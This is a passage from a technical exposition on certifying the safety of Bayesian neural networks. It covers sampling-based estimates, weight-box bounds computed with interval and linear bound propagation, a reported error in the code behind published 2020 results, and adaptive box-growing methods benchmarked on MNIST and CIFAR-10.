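Often the user only wants to know whether P_safe exceeds some threshold, say 0.9, and would accept either answer if the truth lies between 0.85 and 0.95. The sequential probability ratio test does this by tracking how many times more probable the results are under P_safe = 0.95 than under P_safe = 0.85. Each pass multiplies this ratio by 0.95/0.85, or about 1.12, and each failure divides it by 3. The user answers "yes" when the ratio reaches 100, which takes 42 passes if there are no failures, and "no" when it falls to 1/100. If P_safe is 0.85 or less, the expected ratio never exceeds 1, and the probability that the ratio ever reaches 100 is at most 1%, however often the user checks it.

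### Results on digits and traffic signs

Cardelli and colleagues compared BNNs trained with HMC, variational inference and dropout. For the strictest test they used a network with 512 hidden units that distinguishes handwritten ones from sevens in the standard MNIST dataset. The inner test used a reachability tool to find the largest and smallest outputs over T. The tool was too slow for whole images, so T covered only a small patch of each of two images.

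As Cardelli and colleagues enlarged T, the probability of safety fell gradually for HMC and variational inference, but for dropout it dropped from 1 to 0 almost at once. Nearly all the dropout networks failed at the same size of T, so they behaved almost like a single network. The three BNNs had similar accuracy, and Cardelli and colleagues suspect that dropout understates the uncertainty about the weights. Two images are weak evidence for that, but the experiment shows that P_safe can depend heavily on the method used to approximate the posterior.

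The experiments on whole images replaced the reachability tool with gradient attacks tailored to each sampled network. They covered 50 digits from all ten classes and a convolutional network that distinguishes two German traffic signs. On the digits, the estimates for dropout were mostly near 0 or 1, while those for HMC were nearer the middle. HMC was more robust to strong attacks. On the traffic signs, it had the highest safety estimates but was sometimes less accurate than the other two methods. These experiments used the version of the measure that also draws class labels at random, so an estimate near the middle can reflect uncertain class probabilities as well as disagreement between networks. Estimating the probability for one digit took 120 seconds on average.

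### How the inner test biases the estimate

The coin-toss argument assumes that the test is always right, but an attack can miss an unsafe input. In that case an unsafe network passes and the estimate comes out too high. An incomplete verifier leaves some safe networks unproved, so the estimate comes out too low. Let p_ver be the probability that the verifier proves a sampled network safe, and p_att the probability that a sampled network survives the attack. Then

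p_ver ≤ P_safe ≤ p_att.

Sampling more networks improves the estimates of p_ver and p_att but does not narrow the gap between them. The confidence level does not measure this gap.

Wicker measured it on several small regression problems, using BNNs with one hidden layer of 50 units and inputs scaled from 0 to 1. The specification allowed each input to change by 0.01 and required the output to stay within 0.05 of the BNN's mean prediction. The attack was projected gradient descent, which takes repeated small steps that increase the loss, and the verifier was bound propagation with intervals. On a dataset about the resistance of yacht hulls, the average estimate over 250 test inputs was 0.995 with the attack and 0.883 with the verifier, so P_safe is high either way. On a dataset about a robot arm, the estimates were above 0.95 with the attack and 0.471 with the verifier. They don't establish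 whether most of these networks are safe, and drawing a thousand more networks would not resolve this.

On a third dataset, about ship propulsion, the attack succeeded against every sampled network at every test input, so the attack alone was enough to estimate the probability of safety.

A complete verifier would close the gap between the lower and upper estimates, but it is often too slow to run on every sampled network. It is faster to attack each network first, run an incomplete verifier on those where the attack finds no unsafe output, and use the complete verifier only on those still undecided. Networks that remain undecided when time runs out count as unsafe in the lower estimate and as safe in the upper one.

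### Whole drives in a simulator

The inner test is simpler when a simulation can check the property directly. Michelmore, Wicker and colleagues (2019), in *Uncertainty Quantification with Statistical Guarantees in End-to-End Autonomous Driving Control*, applied the same sampling formula to a BNN that steers a car from camera images in the CARLA driving simulator. They also use the term "probabilistic safety", but for the probability that the car stays within a safe area for a whole drive. Their definition has no input region T and no adversary. The car follows the BNN's most likely steering angle, which involves no random draw, so the randomness comes from the simulated surroundings. Each simulated drive is one sample, either safe or unsafe. Estimating the probability to within 0.05 at 95% confidence takes 738 drives, and because this number is fixed in advance, the drives can run in parallel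 on many computers.

The controllers learned to take the first exit of a roundabout in clear weather at noon, and were then tested in other weather as well. Variational inference had a safety probability of 0.91, HMC 0.766 and dropout 0.58, each with a margin of 0.05. Dropout was the only method with a perfect score in the training conditions, and its overall figure was 0.87 before the rainy drives were included. The ranking therefore depends on the mix of weather in the test. A statistical guarantee applies only to the distribution that produced the samples, so it does not cover a road with more rain.

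Michelmore and colleagues also estimate, while the car is moving, the probability that a network drawn from q would steer within a small distance of the chosen angle. This is P_safe with a single image as T and an interval around the BNN's decision as S. In their warning system, a value below 0.7 slows the car and alerts the driver, and a value below 0.6 makes the car brake and hand over control. A further warning, based on another measure of uncertainty, also slows the car. With an obstacle 40 metres ahead in unfamiliar conditions, the system raised the probability of a safe drive from 0.00 to 0.90. The steering itself did not improve, but the network's uncertainty rose near the obstacle, and the system used that as a signal to stop. In the training conditions, the car drove safely without prompting the driver to take over.

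### The remaining chance of failure

Each of these estimates has a probability of up to γ of missing the true P_safe by more than the stated margin, because the sampled networks may be unrepresentative. Such an error cannot be detected from the result itself. In a safety-critical setting, a bound that fails 1% of the time may seem unacceptable.

But γ can be as small as the user likes. At θ = 0.05, lowering it from 1% to one in a million raises the sample from 1,060 networks to 2,902, and one in a trillion takes 5,665. At that level, a software bug is a far more likely source of error than an unlucky sample. The same calculation works for large test sets. If the user wants the estimates for 10,000 images to all be right with 99% confidence, each may fail with probability one in a million, so 2,902 networks are again enough. The same networks can be used for every image, because the probability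 that any estimate fails is at most the sum of the individual probabilities, which is 1%, whether or not the failures are independent.

I think this reply answers the objection as stated, but it does not help with very high safety requirements. To show with 99% confidence that P_safe is at least 0.9999, a user needs about 46,000 passes without a failure, and each nine added to that threshold multiplies the number of passes by ten.

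Testing sampled networks also doesn't show which other weights are safe. Under a Gaussian q, any finite set of tested weight vectors has probability zero, so the next network drawn will almost surely be untested. A manufacturer who draws separate weights for each vehicle would have to test each vehicle's network. Certified bounds instead require searching the weight space for whole regions of safe weights, as Batten, Hosseini and Lomuscio (2024) explain in *Tight Verification of Probabilistic Robustness in Bayesian Neural Networks*. The resulting lower bound on P_safe always holds, and any weights later drawn that fall in such a region are known to be safe without further testing.

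## Certified bounds from boxes of safe weights

A region of safe weights raises the lower bound on P_safe only if we can verify that every network in it is safe and compute the region's probability under q. Both steps are manageable when the region is a weight box, in which each weight ranges over its own interval. Wicker and colleagues used such boxes in their 2020 method, and their 2023 paper extends it to upper bounds and other kinds of posterior.

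### The algorithm

Suppose q is a Gaussian with independent weights, where weight j has mean μⱼ and standard deviation σⱼ. The user chooses a number of rounds N and a margin γ, which sets the width of the boxes. Each round has four steps:

1. Draw a weight vector w′ from q.
2. Build a box around it, in which weight j ranges from w′ⱼ − γσⱼ to w′ⱼ + γσⱼ.
3. Compute a range that contains the output f^w(x) for every input x in T and every weight vector w in the box.
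4. Keep the box if the whole range lies inside S, and discard it otherwise.

Every network in a kept box is safe on all of T. The kept boxes therefore lie inside H, and their total probability is a lower bound on P_safe. If they do not overlap, and box i lets weight j range from lᵢⱼ to uᵢⱼ, then

P_safe ≥ Σᵢ Πⱼ ½ [ erf((μⱼ − lᵢⱼ) / (√2 σⱼ)) − erf((μⱼ − uᵢⱼ) / (√2 σⱼ)) ].

Here erf is the error function. For k > 0, erf(k/√2) is the probability that a Gaussian variable lies within k standard deviations of its mean. Each factor is the probability that one weight falls in its interval, and the factors multiply because the weights are independent.

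The bound holds with certainty however the boxes are chosen. The algorithm draws them at random from q, which is a simple way to place them where q puts most of its probability. An unlucky draw makes the bound lower, but it remains valid.

A wider margin gives a box more probability but makes it more likely to fail the test in step 4. This trade-off gets worse as networks grow, because the probability of a box is a product with one factor per weight. A box of ±2.5 standard deviations centred on the mean, which is the best case, holds 0.988 of the probability for one weight but only about 4 in a million for a thousand weights. To hold 0.9 of the probability, a single centred box needs a margin of about 3.9 standard deviations for a thousand weights and 5.3 for a million. Boxes that are off-centre hold less. For one weight, moving the centre of a ±2.5 box by one standard deviation lowers its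 probability from 0.988 to 0.933.

Adding boxes is much less effective than widening them. Wicker and colleagues (2023) write that, for a fixed accuracy, the number of boxes N has to grow quadratically with the number of hidden units. If the margin is fixed, N has to grow much faster. With a margin of ±2.5 standard deviations and a thousand weights, a bound of 0.9 requires at least 240,000 boxes, and each further thousand weights multiplies that number by more than 250,000.

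### Why random weights make each layer bilinear

In step 3, the verifier has to cover a whole set of networks at once. Unit i in a layer computes

ζᵢ = Σⱼ Wᵢⱼ zⱼ + bᵢ,

where the zⱼ are the outputs of the previous layer, the Wᵢⱼ are weights and bᵢ is an added constant called a bias. In an ordinary network the weights are known numbers, so ζᵢ is a linear function of the zⱼ plus a constant. In a weight box, both factors of each product Wᵢⱼzⱼ are unknown. The product is then bilinear, meaning that it is linear in either factor while the other stays fixed, but not in the two together.

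A network with one hidden layer contains terms of the form w₂w₁x, which multiply three unknowns, and each further layer adds another unknown to the product. Fixing which ReLUs are on turns the search for a violation into a linear program for an ordinary network, but leaves polynomial terms for a weight box. Mixed-integer linear programming, which many complete verifiers use, allows yes-or-no variables but only linear terms. Batten and colleagues say this is why such verifiers do not apply directly to BNNs.

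The algorithm does not need the exact minimum, though. To keep a box, it has to show that

C f^w(x) + d ≥ 0 for every x in T and every w in the box,

and for that it is enough to find a lower bound on each row that is not negative. Wicker and colleagues adapt two forms of bound propagation to do this.

### Interval bound propagation with interval weights

Interval bound propagation (IBP) gives every unit a lowest and a highest possible value, and computes these layer by layer. Suppose a weight W lies in [W⁻, W⁺] and its input z lies in [z⁻, z⁺]. If we fix z, the product Wz is linear in W, so its smallest value occurs at one end of the weight's interval. The same is true with the roles exchanged. The minimum and maximum therefore lie among the four corner products

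W⁻z⁻, W⁻z⁺, W⁺z⁻ and W⁺z⁺.

For example, if W is in [−1, 2] and z is in [3, 4], the products of their endpoints are −3, −4, 6 and 8, so Wz lies in [−4, 8]. The lowest value of ζᵢ is the sum of the minimum products over all inputs j plus the lower end of the bias, and the highest is the sum of the maximum products plus the upper end. The usual activation functions never decrease, so applying them to both ends gives the interval for the next layer. If an activation function rises and falls, we split it into pieces that only rise or only fall.

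IBP visits each weight once. With L hidden layers and a largest weight matrix of size n × m, the cost per box is O(Lnm), similar to evaluating the network a few times. The error-function product takes one factor per weight, so it does not change this order of growth. (The 2023 paper multiplies the two costs to get the total, but the steps run one after the other, so the costs add.)

Wicker and colleagues also mention a faster scheme in the 2024 version of their paper. It is based on interval arithmetic that stores a midpoint and a radius for each interval. If W lies within r of its midpoint W₀, and z within s of z₀, then Wz lies within

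|W₀|s + r|z₀| + rs

of W₀z₀. Ordinary matrix multiplication can compute this for a whole layer at once, but the interval can be up to 1.5 times too wide. If W and z both lie in [0, 2], the corner rule gives the exact range [0, 4], while the midpoint rule gives [−2, 4].

The corner rule gives the exact range for a single unit, since each input appears in the sum once and has its own weight. IBP's bounds become loose because it treats the units of a layer as if they could vary independently. Consider the network ReLU(x) − ReLU(x), with weights fixed at 1 and −1 and with x between 0.9 and 1.1. The output is always zero, but IBP allows the first unit to be at 0.9 while the second is at 1.1, so it gives a range from −0.2 to 0.2. If S is [−0.1, 0.1], IBP cannot certify this network even though the weight box has zero width.

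Splitting T in half helps in such a case, because the reported range shrinks to [−0.1, 0.1] on each half and both halves pass. The algorithm can keep a weight box that passes on every part of T. When T consists of several boxes, Wicker and colleagues instead compute P_safe separately for each part and combine the values with a union bound. With three parts at 0.99 each, this guarantees only 0.97 for the whole.

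Another improvement is to multiply C into the last weight matrix before propagating the intervals. This gives tighter bounds when a classification requirement such as y₁ − y₂ ≥ 0 compares two outputs that depend on the same hidden units. For example, suppose there is one hidden unit z in [1, 3], with y₁ = W₁z, y₂ = W₂z, W₁ in [2, 2.1] and W₂ in [1, 1.1]. Bounding the outputs separately gives y₁ ≥ 2 and y₂ ≤ 3.3, so the lower bound on the difference is −1.3. If we subtract the weights first, W₁ − W₂ lies in [0.9, 1.1], so the difference is at least 0.9 and the requirement holds for the whole box.

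### Linear bound propagation and the McCormick inequalities

Linear bound propagation (LBP) keeps track of how units depend on the same inputs and weights. For each unit, it computes linear functions as lower and upper bounds instead of two numbers. In an ordinary network, only the activation functions need approximating. If a ReLU's input lies in [l, u], with l negative and u positive, its output lies between zero and the straight line from (l, 0) to (u, u). A ReLU that is active throughout the interval is already linear.

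With interval weights, the products Wz need linear bounds too. These come from inequalities that McCormick published in 1976. Since W − W⁻ and z − z⁻ are never negative, neither is their product. Expanding (W − W⁻)(z − z⁻) ≥ 0 gives

Wz ≥ W⁻z + Wz⁻ − W⁻z⁻,

and expanding (W⁺ − W)(z − z⁻) ≥ 0 gives

Wz ≤ W⁺z + Wz⁻ − W⁺z⁻.

Both right-hand sides are linear because W⁻, W⁺ and z⁻ are known numbers. The lower bound falls short of the true product by (W − W⁻)(z − z⁻), which is at most the product of the two interval widths. Halving both widths therefore cuts the largest possible error to a quarter.

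LBP moves from one layer to the next by replacing each z with its linear bound from the previous layer. When bounding from below, it uses the lower bound on z if the coefficient is positive and the upper bound if it is negative. The result is a linear function of the input and all the weights up to that layer. Its minimum over T and the weight box is easy to find by setting each variable to the end of its interval that gives the lower value. The computational complexity is O(L²nm), L times that of IBP, because each layer's functions also have terms for all the earlier layers.

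LBP gives the exact answer for ReLU(x) − ReLU(x). Both units are always on, so the bound for each is x itself, and the two cancel.

LBP is usually, but not always, tighter than IBP. If W and z both lie in [−1, 1], the corner rule gives a minimum of −1, while the McCormick bound is −z − W − 1, which can be as low as −3. LBP can be looser only when z may be negative, so this does not affect inputs that come from a ReLU, but it can affect the first layer or networks with other activation functions. Both bounds are valid, so a user who runs both methods can take the tighter one at each unit.

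*Abstract Gradient Training* (2025) extends CROWN to networks whose weights and biases are intervals. CROWN is a form of LBP that works in the opposite direction, from a layer's output back to the network's input. Any verifier that handles interval weights and biases can replace IBP or LBP in step 3, and one with tighter bounds can certify wider boxes.

### A network with two weights

An example is the network f(x) = w₂ · ReLU(w₁x), with x between 0.9 and 1.1. Under q, the weights are independent, each with mean 1 and standard deviation 0.1. The output is safe if it is at least 0.5.

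Let the sampled weight vector be the mean itself, (1, 1), and let the margin be 2.5 standard deviations. Both weights then range from 0.75 to 1.25. IBP computes the range of the hidden unit as 0.75 × 0.9 = 0.675 to 1.25 × 1.1 = 1.375. The smallest output is 0.75 × 0.675, or about 0.506. This is above 0.5, so the algorithm keeps the box. Each weight falls in its interval with probability 0.9876, and the square of that is 0.975. The certificate is

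P_safe ≥ 0.975.

With a margin of 3 standard deviations, the weights can fall to 0.7. The smallest output is then 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.9 = 0.441, so the algorithm discards the whole box and counts none of its probability toward the bound, even though it could have certified the smaller box with a margin of 2.5.

(The pseudocode in both papers multiplies the margin by the variance of each weight, although the 2023 experiments state their margins in standard deviations. In this example the variance is 0.01, so γ = 2.5 would give intervals of only ±0.025. The bound would still be valid, but it would be about 0.04.)

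A network is safe exactly when w₁ is positive and 0.9w₁w₂ is at least 0.5. Integrating q over that set gives a true P_safe of about 0.9998, so the certificate misses about 0.0245 of safe probability. The loss comes entirely from the shape of the box. IBP adds nothing to it, because its bound of 0.506 is the true minimum over the box, and LBP gives the same bound.

About half of the missing probability comes from networks with a weight above 1.25 and no weight below 0.75. These networks are all safe because larger weights only raise the output here. A box from 0.75 to 2 for both weights has the same minimum output, 0.506, and certifies a safety probability of 0.988.

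The rest belongs to networks with at least one weight below 0.75. Nearly all of these are also safe, because the other weight is usually large enough to compensate. For example, with w₁ = 0.7 and w₂ = 1, the smallest output is 0.63. But a box that contains both (0.7, 1) and (1, 0.7) also contains (0.7, 0.7), which is unsafe. The edge of H is curved, so a single box cannot match it. Covering more of H requires several boxes, or boxes whose shape adapts to the network, as in the method of Batten and colleagues.

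### Upper bounds from unsafe boxes

A lower bound of 0.3 may mean that the BNN is unsafe, or just that the method is too weak to prove it safe. The 2023 paper by Wicker and colleagues adds an upper bound, which can distinguish the two cases. It looks for unsafe boxes, in which every weight vector violates the specification. If a collection of unsafe boxes without overlaps has total probability v, then

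P_safe ≤ 1 − v.

A single bad input makes a network unsafe, so this test does not have to cover all of T. After drawing w′, it attacks the network f^w′ with a standard gradient method to find an input in T whose output is outside S. It then propagates the weight box with that input. If the resulting output range lies entirely outside S, every network in the box fails on that input. To show this, it is enough that one row of C y + d is negative over the whole range. If the range is partly inside S, the test is inconclusive.

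In the two-weight example, suppose the output must be at least 1.5. The attack on the mean network finds x = 0.9, where the output is 0.9. Over the ±2.5 box, the output at this input ranges from 0.506 to 1.406, always below 1.5. The whole box is therefore unsafe, and P_safe is at most 0.025. Propagating all of T would have raised the top of the range to 1.719 and left the box undecided.

The bound is valid whichever input in T the attack picks, but a weak attack makes it looser. If the attack had picked x = 1.1, the range would again have reached 1.719. The method also misses boxes in which every network fails on some input but no single input makes them all fail. Smaller boxes make this less likely, because similar networks tend to fail on the same inputs.

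The gap between the two bounds is the total probability of the weights that the algorithm could not classify. Some of these weights lie outside every box it tried, and others lie in boxes that contain both safe and unsafe weights, which no verifier could certify as entirely safe or entirely unsafe. Wicker and colleagues note that the bounds need not converge to P_safe as N grows, because the errors from bound propagation remain.

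### Overlapping boxes

The sum of box probabilities is a valid bound only if the boxes do not overlap, since otherwise it counts some weights more than once. In the two-weight example, consider these boxes:

- A: w₁ from 0.7 to 2 and w₂ from 0.8 to 2
- B: w₁ from 0.8 to 2 and w₂ from 0.7 to 2

Both boxes are safe, with a smallest output of 0.7 × 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.504. Each has a probability of 0.976, so their probabilities add up to 1.952, which cannot be a probability.

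The 2020 algorithm merges overlapping boxes before it adds up their probabilities, but the union of two boxes is usually not a box. The smallest box that contains A and B includes the unsafe point (0.7, 0.7). Cutting the overlap out of B leaves a safe region, but describing such a region can take up to two new boxes per weight, which is two million boxes for a single overlap in a network with a million weights.

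The 2023 version keeps the boxes unchanged and corrects the sum for their overlap. Two intervals overlap in an interval, so the overlap of two boxes is either empty or another box, and the error-function product gives its probability. In the overlap of A and B, both weights range from 0.8 to 2, and the probability is 0.955. Subtracting this from 1.952 gives a certified bound of 0.997. Two well-chosen boxes therefore cover most of the probability that the single ±2.5 box missed.

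For more than two boxes, let s₁ be the sum of their probabilities, s₂ the sum over all pairwise overlaps, s₃ the sum over all overlaps of three boxes, and so on. The probability of the union is

s₁ − s₂ + s₃ − s₄ + …

up to the number of boxes. The Bonferroni inequalities concern what happens if we stop early. Stopping after an even number of terms gives a value that is never too high, and stopping after an odd number gives one that is never too low. A certificate needs a value that is never too high for the safe boxes and also for the unsafe ones, since the upper bound on P_safe subtracts the probability of the unsafe boxes from 1. So s₁ − s₂ is the simplest valid choice in both cases. (The formula printed in the 2023 paper starts with a minus sign and refers to unions where it needs overlaps.)

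The correction sums over all pairs of boxes, and a thousand boxes have 499,500 pairs. Heavy overlap can also make the bound s₁ − s₂ useless. For example, five copies of a box with probability 0.5 give s₁ = 2.5 and s₂ = 5, so the bound is −2.5. The bound remains valid if boxes are dropped, and dropping four of the five copies restores it to 0.5.

Overlaps are common in small networks but rare in large ones, because two boxes are disjoint if their intervals for even one weight don't overlap. With a margin of 2.5 standard deviations, the boxes around two independent draws from q overlap with probability about 0.67 for a network with 1,000 weights and 0.02 for one with 10,000.

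### Correlated Gaussians and sampled posteriors

The test of whether a box is safe does not involve the posterior q, so using a different posterior changes only the step that computes the box's probability.

If the weights are correlated under q, the probability of a box is no longer a product of one-dimensional terms. Wicker and colleagues suggest estimating it by Monte Carlo sampling and reusing the sampled weights as centres for the boxes. The boxes are still certified, but the bound on P_safe becomes statistical because their probability is only estimated.

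Šidák's inequality avoids this for boxes centred on the mean. A Gaussian vector with any correlations falls in such a box with at least the probability that the product formula gives. The product formula, with each weight's own standard deviation, therefore still gives a certified lower bound. In the two-weight example, correlation between w₁ and w₂ can only raise the probability of the ±2.5 box above 0.975, and it reaches 0.988 at perfect correlation.

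When a BNN predicts from a stored list of HMC samples, q assigns probability only to the samples in that list. The 2023 paper sets the margin to zero here, so each box shrinks to a single point with the probability of its list entry. Distinct points never overlap, so the Bonferroni correction is unnecessary. Because each test has fixed weights, the layers are linear and any ordinary verifier works, including a complete one. But each test covers only one entry. Checking 100 networks out of 1,000 cannot give a lower bound above 0.1, whereas a single wide box can cover most of a Gaussian posterior for a small network.

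If the list is instead meant to represent a continuous posterior, single points have probability zero, so the boxes need some width. The share of HMC samples that fall in a box estimates the box's probability, so the bound is statistical again.

### Approximate and exact posteriors

The certificate applies to q, which only approximates the exact posterior p(w | D), so it may be a poor guide to what the data imply. In the earlier example f^w(x) = wx, the safe weights run from −1.5 to 1.5. If the exact posterior has mean 1 and standard deviation 0.5, the probability of safety is 0.84. If q is overconfident, with the same mean but a standard deviation of 0.1, P_safe under q is above 0.999999, and a certificate stating this would be correct. In the extreme case, a q that puts all its probability on one safe weight vector has P_safe = 1, however little the data support that choice.

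The standard reply is that q is the model in use, since the operator draws weights from q or averages predictions over it and never has access to the exact posterior. Wicker and colleagues rely on the same distinction when they argue against verifying a Gaussian process in place of the BNN, because the guarantee would not cover the BNN.

This reply is convincing when the concern is the safety of a deployed system. If the weights come from q, the probability of deploying an unsafe network is 1 − P_safe under q, whether or not q is a good posterior. The reply does not help someone who reads P_safe as a measure of how strongly the data support the claim that a network is safe, or who uses it to check whether the data justify a BNN's uncertainty about unfamiliar inputs.

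A bound on the distance between the two distributions would extend the certificate from q to the exact posterior. The total variation distance between them is the largest difference in the probability that they give to any set of weights. H is one such set, so if the distance is at most 0.05 and P_safe is at least 0.975 under q, P_safe is at least 0.925 under the exact posterior. But the distance is hard to find. Variational inference minimises a divergence that would give a bound on it, but training computes this divergence only up to an unknown constant, so the user can see that it is falling but not how large it is.

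The safety of a box does not depend on q. If someone later finds a better approximation or updates the posterior with new data, a box that the verifier has accepted remains safe, and only its probability needs to be recomputed.

### Interval weights beyond Bayesian networks

Because a safe box needs no probability distribution, it is also useful for networks that are not Bayesian. *Provably Safe Model Updates* (2025) describes how the interval method spread from BNNs to explainability, control, robustness to rounded weights, and continual learning, in which a network learns new tasks without losing old abilities. Continual learning uses a safe region to limit training. *SafeAdapt* (2026) does this for reinforcement learning, where a network learns how to act by trial and error. It computes a region of weights in which the network meets a safety specification, then trains on new tasks and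 moves the weights back into the region whenever a training step takes them outside. Every version of the network that training produces therefore meets the original specification.

IBP's loose bounds are a problem here too. *Provably Safe Model Updates* reports that an earlier method for continual learning used learning rates, which set the size of training steps, from 1,000 down to 10⁻²⁰, and attributes this range to loose intervals. *SafeAdapt* notes that deeper networks give looser bounds and so smaller certified regions. Both works therefore optimise the region instead of fixing its shape in advance.

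Averaging safe networks can produce an unsafe one, so the combined weights in federated learning need their own safety check. *Certified Uncertainty Propagation in One-Shot Federated Bayesian Models via Posterior Event Transport* uses IBP for this check, which works because a weighted average of one box from each client is also a box.

Interval weights can also describe the effect of changes in the training data. *Abstract Gradient Training* keeps an interval for each weight throughout training that contains every value the weight could reach if someone altered a limited part of the data. This gives guarantees against data poisoning, in which an attacker plants harmful training examples. *Certification-Enhanced Generalization Bounds* (Elmecker-Plakolm and Wicker, 2026) uses the same intervals to bound how much the loss can change when one training example is replaced. If the change is small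 for the observed data set and for data sets close to it, the network's expected performance on new data cannot be much worse than its performance on the training data. The paper applies the method to problems as large as training the final classification layer of a large language model.

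## How tight the certified bounds are

A certified lower bound of zero is always correct, so the weight-box method is only useful if its bounds come close to the true P_safe. With a fixed margin, the probability inside a box falls quickly as the number of weights grows. In an example from Batten and colleagues, a centred box of ±3 standard deviations holds less than 8% of the probability for 1,000 weights. A box around a random draw holds far less. Its average probability is the chance that a second draw lies within the margin of the first in every weight. The difference between two draws has a standard deviation √2 times that of a single draw, so for 1,000 weights and a margin of ±3 standard deviations, this chance is about 10⁻¹⁵.

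Widening the box captures more of the probability. Even if the box is centered on a random draw of the weights, a margin of only about ±7 standard deviations captures half the probability for a network with a million weights. However, a box that wide is hard to certify.

### Why wide boxes fail

Suppose a unit adds up 400 weights, each multiplied by an input of 1. Under q the weights are independent, each with standard deviation σ, so their deviations mostly cancel and the sum has a standard deviation of only 20σ. But a box that lets each weight vary by ±5σ includes the case where all 400 weights are at their lower ends, which lowers the sum by 2,000σ. The verifier has to show that the network is safe even in that case, although q practically never produces such a network.

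Now suppose the output is safe as long as the sum falls no more than 200σ below its mean. That is 10 standard deviations of the sum, so P_safe differs from 1 by less than 10⁻²³. In a safe box, the lower limits on the 400 weights can average at most 0.5σ below their means, because 400 × 0.5 = 200, and the weights need no upper limits. The most probable such box puts every lower limit 0.5σ below the mean, and its probability is 0.6915⁴⁰⁰, or about 10⁻⁶⁴. A better verifier would not help, because interval propagation is already exact here. For one box to hold even 58% of the probability, the output would have to stay safe when the sum falls 1,200σ below its mean, which is 60 standard deviations of the sum.

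A single box therefore gives a tight bound only if the output hardly depends on which weights are sampled from q. Using more boxes does not solve this in a large network, because the number needed grows too fast.

### The 2020 results and the error in the code

The first published bounds looked much better than this arithmetic suggests. Wicker and colleagues (2020) tested a BNN for vertical collision avoidance, which tells an aircraft whether to climb or descend when another approaches. The network has four inputs, 512 hidden units and nine possible advisories, so about 7,200 weights. Two of the four properties tested each require a particular advisory, to descend or to climb at 1,500 feet per minute or more, throughout a region where it is correct. The other two forbid these advisories in a region where they would be wrong. IBP gave lower bounds of 0.974 and 0.970 for the first two properties.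 LBP gave 0.980 and 0.987 but took about five times as long. Both methods gave 0.9999 for the other two.

On MNIST, the paper reports a P_safe above 0.9 for more than half of 100 test images, using a network with two hidden layers of 256 units. For two layers of 512 units, it reports an average bound within 5% of an estimate from 500 sampled networks.

When Batten and colleagues reran the method, they found that the accompanying code computes the probability of the safe boxes incorrectly. The correct procedure multiplies the probabilities of the intervals within each box, then adds the boxes' probabilities and corrects for overlaps. The code instead merges all the intervals that each weight has in the accepted boxes, computes the probability of each merged set, and multiplies these probabilities across the weights. The result includes combinations of intervals that never occurred together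 in any box, so the verifier never checked them.

Two weights are enough to show the effect. Divide a square into four equal smaller squares, each with probability 1/4:

| | w₁ low | w₁ high |
|---|---|---|
| **w₂ high** | not checked | safe |
| **w₂ low** | safe | not checked |

The two safe squares have a total probability of 1/2. But together they include both the low and high intervals of w₁ and of w₂, so each weight's merged set has probability 1. The code multiplies 1 by 1 and returns 1, even though the two unchecked squares may be entirely unsafe.

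The error grows with the number of weights. If two boxes split the range of each of 1,000 weights in half in this way, together they contain 2⁻⁹⁹⁹ of the probability, but the code still returns 1. The error also grows with the number of boxes, because each new box widens the merged sets. For a network the size of the collision-avoidance one, the code would return a value above 0.999 for 2,000 accepted boxes of ±2.5 standard deviations, although the boxes could contain at most 10⁻³⁵ of the probability.

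The 2020 paper's formula for boxes without overlaps is correct. Its brief description of the preceding step, that the algorithm handles overlapping boxes "by merging them iteratively over each dimension", fits what the code does. Batten and colleagues also asked two machine-learning experts to check that part of the code, without suggesting that it contained a mistake, and both found the same mistake.

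The published probabilities are not certified bounds, although the theory and the verifier's result for each individual box are unaffected. On the same MNIST networks, the corrected code gives an average bound of 72% for two layers of 256 units and 22% for two layers of 512. Batten and colleagues did not rerun the collision-avoidance tests, so there is no corrected figure to replace the 0.97 to 0.9999.

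### Boxes that grow

If a fixed margin is slightly too wide, the whole box is discarded, as happened in the last section with the two-weight network f(x) = w₂ · ReLU(w₁x). Batten and colleagues propose two algorithms that find the margin for each box automatically.

The first, Pure Iterative Expansion (PIE), starts with a small box of ±λ standard deviations around a sampled weight vector. If the verifier accepts it, PIE tries ±2λ, then ±3λ, and so on until a box fails, and keeps the last one that passed. With λ = 0.5 and a start at the mean in the two-weight example, the verifier would accept five boxes and reject the sixth, so PIE would certify 0.975 with no need to guess the margin.

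The second, Gradient-guided Iterative Expansion (GIE), also lets the box grow faster on the sides where growth is likely to be harmless. It assumes safety is a single linear requirement, a · y ≥ b, and computes the gradient of a · f^w(x) with respect to each weight at the sampled weights and the original input. If raising a weight raises this value, GIE stretches the upper side of that weight's interval by a factor of 1 + ρ. If raising the weight lowers the value, GIE stretches the lower side, and if the gradient is zero, it stretches both. Zero gradients are common in ReLU networks because a weight feeding into an inactive unit doesn't affect the output until the unit turns on.

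In the two-weight example, both gradients are positive. With ρ = 1, each upward step is twice as long as each downward step, so after five steps both weights range from 0.75 to 1.5. The smallest output depends only on the lower ends of these ranges, so it is still 0.506, and the certificate rises from 0.975 to 0.988.

Gradients describe the network only near the sampled weights, and a larger box can turn on units that were off there. Batten and colleagues note that GIE can therefore do worse than PIE if ρ is too large. They also state that both algorithms always do at least as well as fixed boxes, given the same sampled weights. This is true of PIE, whose first box is the fixed box, but not always of GIE, whose first box is already stretched. For example, suppose the network is 1 − ReLU(w), the output must be at least 0.5, and the sampled weight is w = −1 with σ = 1. A fixed margin of 1.4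 gives a range up to 0.4, where the output is 0.6, so the box passes. The gradient is zero at w = −1, so with ρ = 0.1 GIE starts with a margin of 1.54. Its range extends to 0.54, where the output is 0.46, so the box fails and GIE keeps nothing. Trying the unstretched box whenever the first one fails would restore the guarantee. In practice λ is small, so the problem should rarely matter.

### What the adaptive methods achieve

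Batten and colleagues compared the three methods on MNIST and CIFAR-10, with the same limit on LBP calls per image. To make the comparison fair to the old method, they searched for the best margin for the fixed boxes. The last three columns of the table show the average lower bound on P_safe over the test images, in per cent. A name such as 2x256 means two hidden layers of 256 units each.

| Network | Accuracy (%) | Input change ε | Fixed boxes | PIE | GIE |
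|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST 1x128 | 96 | 0.025 | 26.0 | 56.9 | 58.4 |
| MNIST 1x256 | 94 | 0.025 | 22.0 | 50.0 | 51.2 |
| MNIST 1x512 | 94 | 0.025 | 10.0 | 35.0 | 37.3 |
| MNIST 2x256 | 92 | 0.001 | 72.0 | 74.0 | 74.0 |
| MNIST 2x512 | 82 | 0.001 | 22.0 | 22.0 | 26.1 |
| MNIST 2x1024 | 68 | 0.001 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| MNIST 2x50 | 96 | 0.01 | 58.6 | 67.3 | 71.8 |
| MNIST 2x150 | 92 | 0.001 | 49.8 | 54.9 | 56.4 |
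| CIFAR-10, convolutional | 72 | printed as 0 | 22.0 | 27.1 | 35.6 |

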